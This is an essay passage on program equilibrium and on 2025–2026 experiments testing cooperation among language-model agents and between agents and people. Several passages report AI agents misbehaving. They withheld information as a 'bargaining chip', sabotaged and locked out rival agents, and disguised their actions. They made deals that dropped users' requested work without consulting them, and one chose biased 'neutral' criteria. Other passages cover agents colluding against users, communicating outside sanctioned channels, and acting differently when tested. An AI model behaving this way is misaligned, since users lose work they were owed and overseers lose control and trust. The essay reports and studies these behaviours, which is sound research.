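Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) shows how programs can cooperate without proofs. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one cooperates outright and the rest copy it. This takes 20 runs on average when *e* is 0.05. If *e* were 0, the programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, which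 starts by cooperating and then copies the other player.

A player who always defects against this program gets 37 when it cooperates outright and 17 when it simulates and copies. Defecting does not pay as long as

37*e* + 17(1 − *e*) ≤ 30, which gives *e* ≤ (30 − 17)/(37 − 17) = 0.65.

A much smaller *e* is safer. At 0.05, the program's expected payoff against an opponent that always defects is 16.15, only slightly less than the 17 it would get by always defecting too.

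One more program matters for people. FairBot cooperates with a partner that always cooperates, although it could get 37 by exploiting it. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and offer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a constant defector. The programs compare like this:

| Program | Its own copy, reworded | Always cooperates | Always defects |
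|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability *e* |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulator all cooperate with one another, provided that PrudentBot allows for the fact that the simulator occasionally cooperates unconditionally. So software from different makers could cooperate even if the makers used quite different methods.

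To cooperate this way, a person would need something that others can inspect and that determines what she will do, such as a program that acts for her. Tennenholtz's example is the simple software that bids for users in eBay auctions. Oesterheld notes that organisations are already partly readable because they have constitutions, laws and announced policies, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists.

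People can also cooperate with software in a simpler way, which requires only one side to be readable. If an AI agent's published rule is to copy whatever the person does, and she moves first, she gets 30 by cooperating and 17 by not cooperating, so she will cooperate. Nobody has to simulate her. But she has to know that the agent is running the published rule, and the agent's owner has to want such a rule. Against an agent like PrudentBot, she would also have to show that she won't help cheats, because someone known to help everybody would get 0.

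### Tests of language models in games with visible code

For years these ideas worked better in theory than in competitions. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played randomly. Oesterheld recalls that many entrants in another early tournament searched the opponent's code for particular words. As far as he remembers, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

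Language models can now do much of the work of reading programs' code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and strategy names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. These scores are high for models that are now well behind the frontier, but the task was easy compared with predicting how a program will treat a partner that is reading its code in turn.

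Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and between rounds the agents could study the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. Two parties with a shared history may not need to read each other's code, which is encouraging for people, who have always relied on history.

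Agents instructed to deceive where it helped did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma where successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting population. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, purely self-interested agents won. All the games had two players and fully visible code, and the models had probably seen tit-for-tat in training.

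In Glass's game, strategies are short descriptions in ordinary English instead of code. One player either splits a sum equally with another or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' descriptions and applies the first player's rule. Of nine strategies, the seven whose choice depended on the other player took the top seven places. The one that always kept the whole sum came last. The one that always shared came eighth, because that strategy and three of the conditional ones gave it nothing. The winner shared with anyone who would share with it, and received a share in eight of its nine games.

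Conditional strategies benefited from having many other conditional strategies in the tournament. Anyone who can write a page of English could enter, but a language model would carry out the page for her, so she couldn't go back on what she had written. Outside the tournament, other players would have to allow for the possibility that she might change her mind.

Reading the agents themselves is harder. In a short program, one line may hold the rule for cooperating. A language model's behaviour comes from the *weights* of a neural network, billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and people can seldom point to the ones that hold a given rule. The same weights also produce different behaviour under different instructions, so a reader would need those instructions too. Oesterheld himself wonders how many real programs anyone can prove things about.

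Running the network is easier than proving things about it. Simulation also suits networks because it treats two programs that act alike in the same way, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. But companies often keep their weights secret, and an agent may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues warn that testing deters cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from real use. A workable compromise is for the network to write a short program, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, that both sides read. This helps only if the program, not the network, makes the final decision.

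### Playing against a copy

Two AI agents that run on the same model may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. Barasz and colleagues quote an argument from the 1980s by J. V. Howard, who compared two rational players in the same position to two good students who are given the same sum and must arrive at the same answer. A player whose opponent will make the same choice should therefore cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

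The match needn't be perfect. Suppose that a copy makes the same choice as I do with probability *q*, and that I treat my own choice as evidence of what it will choose. If I cooperate, I expect 30*q*, because I get 30 when we match and nothing when we don't. If I defect, I expect 17*q* + 37(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better when

30*q* > 37 − 20*q*, which gives *q* > 37/50 = 0.74.

This is *evidential* decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world. *Causal* decision theorists object that we should judge an act only by its effects. They argue that my choice does not cause the copy's choice, so I get more by defecting whatever the copy does. On this view, a player who cooperates because of the correlation gives up some gain for evidence that the copy will cooperate, without influencing what the copy does.

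The usual reply is that "whatever the copy does" wrongly assumes the two programs choose independently. Identical programs that get identical inputs and use no randomness must make the same choice, so the outcomes worth 37 and 0 are impossible and only those worth 30 and 17 remain. The causal theorist can accept this and still say that one copy's choice doesn't control the other's.

Philosophers have not settled whether a program should cooperate with its own copy, but a developer who builds both copies can largely avoid the question. The developer's decision causes what both copies do, so even a causal decision theorist who cared about their total payoff would build them to cooperate. The question is harder to avoid if the copies serve rival owners, each of whom can change the instructions of only one. Copies that reason like causal decision theorists will all defect.

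In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that a partner's decision-making was anywhere from 0 to 100% similar to their own, then had each model play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%.

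That range roughly fits the game's payoffs. A model that treated the similarity score as the chance that its partner would make the same choice should switch to cooperating at 75%. If it assumed that a partner who didn't match would defect regardless, it should switch at 50%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, with little about the common good. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned along the lines of causal decision theory and defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and was zero above that.

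The models were much worse at judging whether the score meant anything. When the researchers said it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models recognised it as noise, and even those two sometimes had cooperation rates of 100%. Models also rated themselves as similar to others whose answers on a hard exam were very different. People make related mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. But an AI agent that bases its cooperation on a score is easy to fool, because anyone can make one up.

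A person has no exact copy, and Oesterheld says it is hard to tell how alike even two siblings are. She could send a delegate that runs on the same model as the other agents. Its choices might then match theirs closely enough to pass the 0.74 threshold, although its different instructions would lower the match. But the similarity that lets her delegate cooperate with the other agents could also lead it to side with them against her. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

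### Promises that bind, and fast talk

Code can also serve as a promise that its owner can't take back, such as a promise to cooperate if and only if the partner does. This works only while nobody can secretly replace the program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game, which here means that both defect. An owner can usually update software overnight, so somebody has to guarantee that the program the other side read is the one that runs, for example by running both programs on a computer that neither player controls.

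People have a good substitute in legal contracts, which *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* also describes as conditional commitments, since each side binds itself on condition that the other does. But contracts cost money to write and enforce. Mutual cooperation is worth 13 more to each player than mutual defection, so a contract that costs more than 13 isn't worth having. Programs can make binding deals that are far too small to justify paying a lawyer.

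A deposit is often cheaper than a contract. If a person would lose a deposit of more than 7 by defecting, she does better by cooperating with a partner who cooperates. If she would lose more than 17, she does better by cooperating whatever her partner does. She needs only the money, a trustworthy holder (which could be a program) and some way for the holder to see what she did.

Binding promises can also hurt people outside the deal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions shops that promise to match any competitor's price. No shop can then win business by charging less, and all of them can end up charging customers what a monopolist would. Binding promises can hurt people inside the deal too. H, the freight broker, could expect between 1.5 and 2 from bargaining with A and B, depending on how the talks worked. If A and B first bind themselves to offer her 1.1 and nothing more,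 she can only take it or go back to making 1 alone. She could try to commit before they do, perhaps through a delegate that refuses anything below 1.9. But if both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, the deal fails and everyone loses what they would have gained from it.

Players can also use programs to commit to disclosing information only under certain conditions. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, using programs that determine what to reveal as well as how to act. For example, two firms' agents could each disclose their firm's costs only if the other did the same. People can do something similar by showing their records to an auditor both sides trust, but it takes longer.

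Software agents can communicate quickly and with little effort, which makes the other methods easier to use but does not bind anyone. Agents can agree on a common program before they play, which solves the problem of the stray space. They can also split a risky exchange into small pieces. If two agents that don't trust each other want to swap a thousand files, they can swap one at a time and stop at the first failure, so a cheat gains only one file. This turns one large prisoner's dilemma into a thousand small ones, and it works best if neither side knows which exchange will be the last.

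People also split exchanges into steps, as when they pay a builder in instalments, but each step takes up their time. If a person needed a minute to check each file, the swap would take her almost 17 hours. She can use fewer and larger instalments, with more at risk in each, or let a delegate handle the exchange within limits she sets. The delegate can keep up with the other agents, but she has to set those limits before the talks begin and may not learn what it agreed to until they are over.

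## Testing whether AI agents cooperate with each other

Software has many ways to cooperate, but AI agents may not use them. In 2026, researchers ran many experiments on how agents built on language models behave when they work together. The results matter for people's bargaining power, because the more A and B can make without H, the freight broker, the less H can ask for.

### How to build a test

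When two agents share a job and it goes wrong, a good test can distinguish between several explanations. Each agent may have done better by not helping. Both may have tried to help but not known how. One may have had a bad partner, or the job may have suited a single agent better.

The choice of game strongly affects what a test shows about cooperation. An agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may only be following an instruction to maximise its own score. If an agent is told to help and loses nothing by doing so, a failure to help can't be explained this way. In a shared software project, agents may try their best to help and still disrupt each other's work.

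The tester also has to distinguish agents that can't cooperate from agents that won't, and to vary the partners and the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, did this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a known probability that a disaster wipes out everyone's savings. If every player pays 20, the pool reaches 120 and each keeps the remaining 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 unless disaster strikes. Paying is therefore better for the group only if the chance of disaster is above one half.

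Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and any money they paid was lost. When the researchers asked separately which option would earn more, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they hardly changed what they paid. No model consistently kept its money, even when its five partners were scripted never to contribute and the pool could not reach its target.

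Six copies of such a model appear to cooperate very well, but they may only be following a fixed habit of cooperating. That habit could benefit people who have little to offer in return, as long as competition doesn't remove it.

Finally, the tester needs a baseline to compare the team with. This can be one agent doing the whole job, or the same number of agents working separately. The tester should keep the total computing budget equal where possible, since a team may otherwise do better only because it used more computing.

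### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had no reason not to help each other. Ten copies of one model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents started with different shares of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks to do, and each task needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and a sender kept a copy of anything it sent. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

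A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks. This table gives the models' results as a percentage of that maximum:

| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
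| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The last two columns show two versions of the test that the researchers used to look for the cause. In one, code sent every request that the agents' tasks called for, so the model mainly had to decide whether to share. In the other, code answered every request truthfully, so the model only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its work. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when code handled the replies and very badly when code handled the requests. It could evidently do the tasks, so its problem seemed to be sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at requesting what it needed.

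General ability had no clear relation to cooperation across the eight models, although eight are too few to rule one out. The smaller o3-mini finished three times as many tasks as o3. The agents' private notes are consistent with o3 holding back. About 39% of o3's notes contained language about withholding or leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing was for sale. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

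Unwillingness to share is probably only part of the explanation. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and submitted 95% of the tasks it was able to complete. When code made the requests instead, those figures fell to 77% and 61%. Unwillingness to share would not explain the drop in submissions, so the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed the model.

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies:

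- **A protocol.** The instructions spelled out three steps: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%.
- **A bonus.** An agent earned $1,000 for each piece it sent, compared with $10,000 for a finished task. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which was still only half the maximum.
- **Less information.** The researchers hid the other agents' earnings, along with system notices and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled from a very low level. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, though its runs varied enough for that to be chance.

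The researchers think protocols help models that lack skill, while bonuses help models that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini doesn't quite fit, because it seemed unwilling but the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. Both remedies take little effort, so a designer can try them together.

Some models in this experiment withheld help even though they gave up nothing by helping. People who can give AI systems little in return had some reason to hope that the systems would help when doing so took little effort, but they may also need a clear rule or a small reward for helping.

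### When helping has a price

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in games where players gain by acting selfishly: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about funding a public good, a game about trusting someone with an investment, and a game in which two sellers undercut each other. The models played in every combination, and each was told to maximise its own points.

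Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies that found models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. In their own one-off games, nearly all the recent models defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games.

The researchers then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In the scores below, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

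| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same partner again, with a record of recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, with a record of that partner's past play | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Mediation | A third party that can decide for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what players do | 0.80 | 1.00 |

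Contracts work by changing the payoffs. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, the defector is left with 1 and the partner with 2. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

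A *mediator* is a third party that players can let decide for them and that follows announced rules. One such rule is to cooperate for both players if both use the mediator, and to defect for a player who uses it alone. A player then risks nothing by using the mediator, because a partner who stays out can't exploit that player. If both use it, they get 2 each.

With both contracts and mediators, the agents wrote proposals, voted on them and played under the winning one, so one good proposal was enough to give every agent in the group an easy choice. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to hand their decision over to the mediator, even when that was clearly best. Once the simulation had reduced the share of weaker models, the two mechanisms did equally well.

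Reputation did much worse than repetition with a fixed partner. In two of the four games, most models often defected in the first round, before anyone had a record. Those defections went on record, and agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. The average score fell to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, although this should have helped agents tell a cheat from someone who had punished a cheat.

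These agents had the records and used them badly, which weakens one of the hopes that indirect reciprocity offered. A person who deals with many agents, each only once, may gain little from a good reputation unless somebody designs the agents to reward it.

Contracts and mediators are more promising for people, who can use both just as agents can. But in the experiment, every contract was enforced perfectly and at no cost, and every player had a vote on the terms. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) extends the comparison to a simulated marketplace with many goods, and adds sanctions, courts and attackers that try to break the rules.

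### Teams compared with single agents

AI agents that are willing to cooperate can still do it badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 652 tasks in which two coding agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but they usually required changes to the same code. The agents could message each other, and they succeeded only if their combined work passed the tests for both features.

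Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent doing both jobs. The agents often sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partner was doing. Communicating led to fewer conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate.

Later experiments show that teams can do far better when the work suits them. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that shared their findings in a common folder solved 8.0% of games. When five agents worked separately, at least one of them solved the game 2.2% of the time. It would have taken 33 separate agents to match the team.

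Most of that gain came from a few games. In one of them, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. A single agent with five times the usual budget of moves didn't finish that game either, so extra moves alone don't explain the team's success. But when five agents shared one agent's budget, they did worse than a single agent. Park and colleagues conclude that teams need a large enough budget to coordinate and a reliable way to check whether a teammate's idea is an improvement.

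*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that several small teams working in parallel beat both one large team and the same number of lone agents.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose for themselves where to look. When they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

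That is about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the separate agents were told to search only the core code and about half of the team's discoveries were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The two methods also found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. The team's clearest advantage was its freedom to specialise and move to more promising areas, but the experiment can't show how much of that required communication.

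In another of the company's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, and each agent also knew something that the others didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

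Some agents now pool what they know without being told to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models in groups of five copies of the same model. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function at only eight points. All five agents had the same functions but were not told this. They could use a shared message board but did not have to.

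The groups running Google's Argon 4 averaged 0.63 without the board and 0.94 with it, where 1 is a perfect score. They planned together early, and some agents asked others to delay their tests until the first results were in. Two OpenAI models gained about 0.1. Three of Anthropic's four models posted nothing, and the fourth mostly posted final results that no other agent read.

When the researchers allowed 32 test points per function instead of eight, the two OpenAI models gained almost nothing from the board, because each agent could now manage without the others. A person who supplies data or advice to such a group could also lose her place in it if the agents no longer need her help.

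Better teamwork helps H only if it adds more to what all three can make together than to what A and B can make without her.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Anthropic also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were bad whether the agents organised themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. The games ran too fast for people to play and had baffling controls. The company concluded that the models had poor taste in this area and still needed a lot of human direction.

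The agents worked together differently depending on the model. Agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but most were never added to the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 regularly worked on each other's code and still got most of their changes accepted. Judged by the number of accepted changes, agents that barely collaborated would therefore have looked like a successful team.

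In an early version, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. Such similarity is harmless in a file name but can cause problems elsewhere. When agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which left every one of them worse off.

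These agents matched on the worse outcome, even though similarity is supposed to help copies cooperate. Similarity leads agents to make the same choice, whether or not that choice is good. It also helped agents in a pricing game keep prices high together. Including a person or a different model in the group might break this pattern, but Anthropic did not test that.

### Agents with conflicting orders

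Agents that serve different people will sometimes have conflicting orders. To see what happens then, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. The researchers ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, shut each other out of the system and disguised what they were doing. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent won by force or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first locked out the others and then relented. In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

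The 98% figure covers only how the conflict ended, not the harm done along the way. Agents can also reach a truce without consulting the people it affects. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the performance of the three versions and keep the best. The agents whose versions lost then gave up the work their users had asked for. One agent had looked for criteria that would seem neutral while favouring its own language. The outcome was peaceful and perhaps sensible, but two of the three users would have lost out under a deal nobody had consulted them about. When agents ask for a human, the users get a say before the agents settle the matter.

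### Agents that write their own rules

Two lines of research from 2024 looked at how groups of agents behave over longer periods. GovSim simulates agents that share a fishery and must limit their catch to keep the stock from collapsing. Vallinder and Hughes studied how cooperation evolved among copies of a model that could give resources to each other. According to Yadav and colleagues' summary of that study, the result depended on the model, and letting agents spend resources to punish others had mixed effects.

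Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, later extended GovSim so that five agents could change the rules by writing laws as short programs, testing them and voting on them. When there were enough fish for everyone, the community lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving in 75% of the runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5% of the runs without it. That difference could be due to chance, because there were only 40 runs of each kind and several comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the figures were 2.5% with lawmaking and zero without it.

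The agents often proposed removing a member so that the rest could live, but they almost always voted it down. Rehm then put versions of one such law to many voters. 8% voted for it when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. Giving the group a reserve of resources at the start worked much better than voting on whom to remove. It raised the survival rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

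All the members were AI agents, so we can't tell from this how such a group would treat a person. But it suggests that anyone checking an arrangement for fairness should look at what its rules could do later as well as whom they exclude today. For example, a rule that the least productive member leaves when money runs short might pass easily because it doesn't mention anyone by name.

### From the tests to deployed agents

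In most of these experiments, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, but deployed agents will often meet agents that run on different models. When Huynh and colleagues put two different models in one group, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group miss its target. This happened when the other members had contributed exactly their share, but groups that had contributed more could still reach the target.

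Which models would spread also depended on the size of the population and how its members mixed. The researchers simulated users who copy whichever agent earns most. In a single group of six, the model that contributed least took over. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high.

Deployment also brings problems that the tests left out. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that communication in the message-board experiment was free and no agent had a reason to lie. Deployed agents may have rivals, fees to pay and secrets to keep. But they will also have different instructions and histories, so Anthropic expects them to be less uniform than its swarms were. The overall effect of these differences is hard to predict.

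These tests are better at showing how AI agents can behave, and what changes that behaviour, than at showing how often it will occur in use. If adding a contract raises cooperation among the same models in the same games, the contract is very likely the reason. But the 98% truce rate comes from one model in one artificial dispute, and most runs with models from earlier the same year went badly. Some evidence suggests that the problems also occur outside the laboratory. Anthropic based the dispute on behaviour it had seen in actual use, and in July 2026 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation set up their own message board.

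None of these experiments had a person among the players. A high score shows that A and B can work well together. To test whether they would still include H, researchers would have to make her a player too.

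## Testing whether people and machines cooperate

A person and a machine may fail to cooperate because the machine is a bad partner, or because the person treats it worse than she would treat another human being. People tend to cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, which researchers call the *machine penalty*. Both problems matter to H, the freight broker. She has no reason to deal with the ordering system if it cheats her, and if she is wary or unreliable, there is one more reason for the two AI systems to work without her.

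### Separating the partner from the label

Comparing games against people with games against bots isn't enough to tell the two problems apart, because the partner's behaviour and the participant's beliefs change together. The standard design varies them separately. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and told about half of them the truth about their partner:

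| | Told the partner is human | Told the partner is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner is a bot** | 160 people | 188 people |

A difference between the rows comes from how the partner plays. A difference between the columns comes from the label.

The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes long runs of defection. In earlier work from 2018, Crandall and colleagues gave such an algorithm ready-made messages to send. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to about the level that pairs of people reach.

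In the 2019 experiment, players exchanged no messages. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with other people, mostly because cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds while cooperation with bots held steady. But people who thought they were playing a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, whether or not they were right, and bots correctly identified as bots lost their whole advantage. The gap became clear in the second round and lasted until the end.

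Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated the bot like a human. This advice made no difference, although it was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more.

People's reluctance to cooperate can also make the bots less cooperative. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected earnings, and a lower estimate makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. As people defected, that estimate fell, especially for bots that had disclosed that they were bots.

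A variant of the design keeps the partner the same and changes only the label. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each played 50 rounds against partners labelled as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, but how much people cooperated depended on the label. The sample is tiny, though the result agrees with the larger experiment.

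### Fear or temptation

People might defect against a machine because they expect it to defect and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of it.

Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people cooperate less with machines because they distrust them or because they are tempted to exploit them. In nine experiments using five games, participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. The main motive therefore seems to have been temptation. Assurances that the machine is trustworthy won't do much about that, and may even make people more likely to exploit it.

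A machine that always cooperates may invite exploitation, so one that resists exploitation may do better. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested this with 1,152 people and three kinds of language-model agent: selfish, cooperative and fair. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did, even though these agents, like human players, sometimes broke promises they had made before the game.

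The penalty also varies between countries. Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2025) found it in the United States but not in Japan, where people cooperated equally with human and machine partners and felt much the same about exploiting either. The penalty therefore looks more like a social habit, which can change, than a fixed fact about human psychology. Most of the evidence comes from Western participants, however, and the penalty has appeared in large samples of them. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that Fabian Dvorak's team recruited more than 3,000 people for five kinds of two-player game and found that they cooperated less when they knew an AI was making the decisions.

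In two experiments with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger (2025) found that people who had played with a bot later cooperated less with a new human partner. How the bot had behaved also affected how they treated that partner. If this happens outside the laboratory, someone who spends the day outwitting customer-service bots may then cooperate slightly less with colleagues.

### What one conversation changed

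The most detailed recent test is Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, run between March and June 2026 with 234 participants at two British universities. Each person played seven matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In three of the four versions, the partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and participants read in the instructions that it was an AI chatbot. It started each match with no memory of the previous ones.

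| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Matches in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns in which the person defected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 64% | 99.6% |
| AI, one chat before each match | 84% | 27% | 81.5% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 32% | 95% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | – | – |

A single conversation of up to three minutes raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Chat hardly changed the AI's behavior. The AI opened by cooperating in about 90% or more of matches with or without chat, whereas people did so only 50 to 65% of the time when they couldn't talk.

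Once they could talk, there was no sign of a machine penalty. People cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person, a difference at the edge of statistical significance that shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. However, the two versions with chat and an AI partner took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so both main comparisons are also between different groups of students. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter, and differences between the students are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, though they could more easily explain one of 8. They also had no pairs of people playing in silence, so they couldn't measure how large the penalty would have been without talk.

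Talking helped so much because cooperating in a repeated game is sensible only if you expect the other side to cooperate too. The AI used the chat to say how it would play, usually that it would cooperate as long as its partner did, and then did so. Players kept 94 to 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. An older experiment, in *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), supports this explanation. About 60 to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether it was a human or an AI.

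People also seem to have played by different rules against the AI. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategy best fitted each person's choices when chat was available before every round:

| Strategy | Against the AI | Against a person |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 12% | 28% |
| Always defect | 6% | 5% |

People seem to have reciprocated with each other but simply trusted the AI. These estimates are less certain than the cooperation rates, because always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat produce the same choices until someone defects, and only about one round in six against the AI came after a defection. The difference in unconditional cooperation also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

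If the estimates are right, a new worry is that an AI could easily exploit people who cooperate whatever it does. They were safe here only because this AI rarely defected first.

### The less reliable partner

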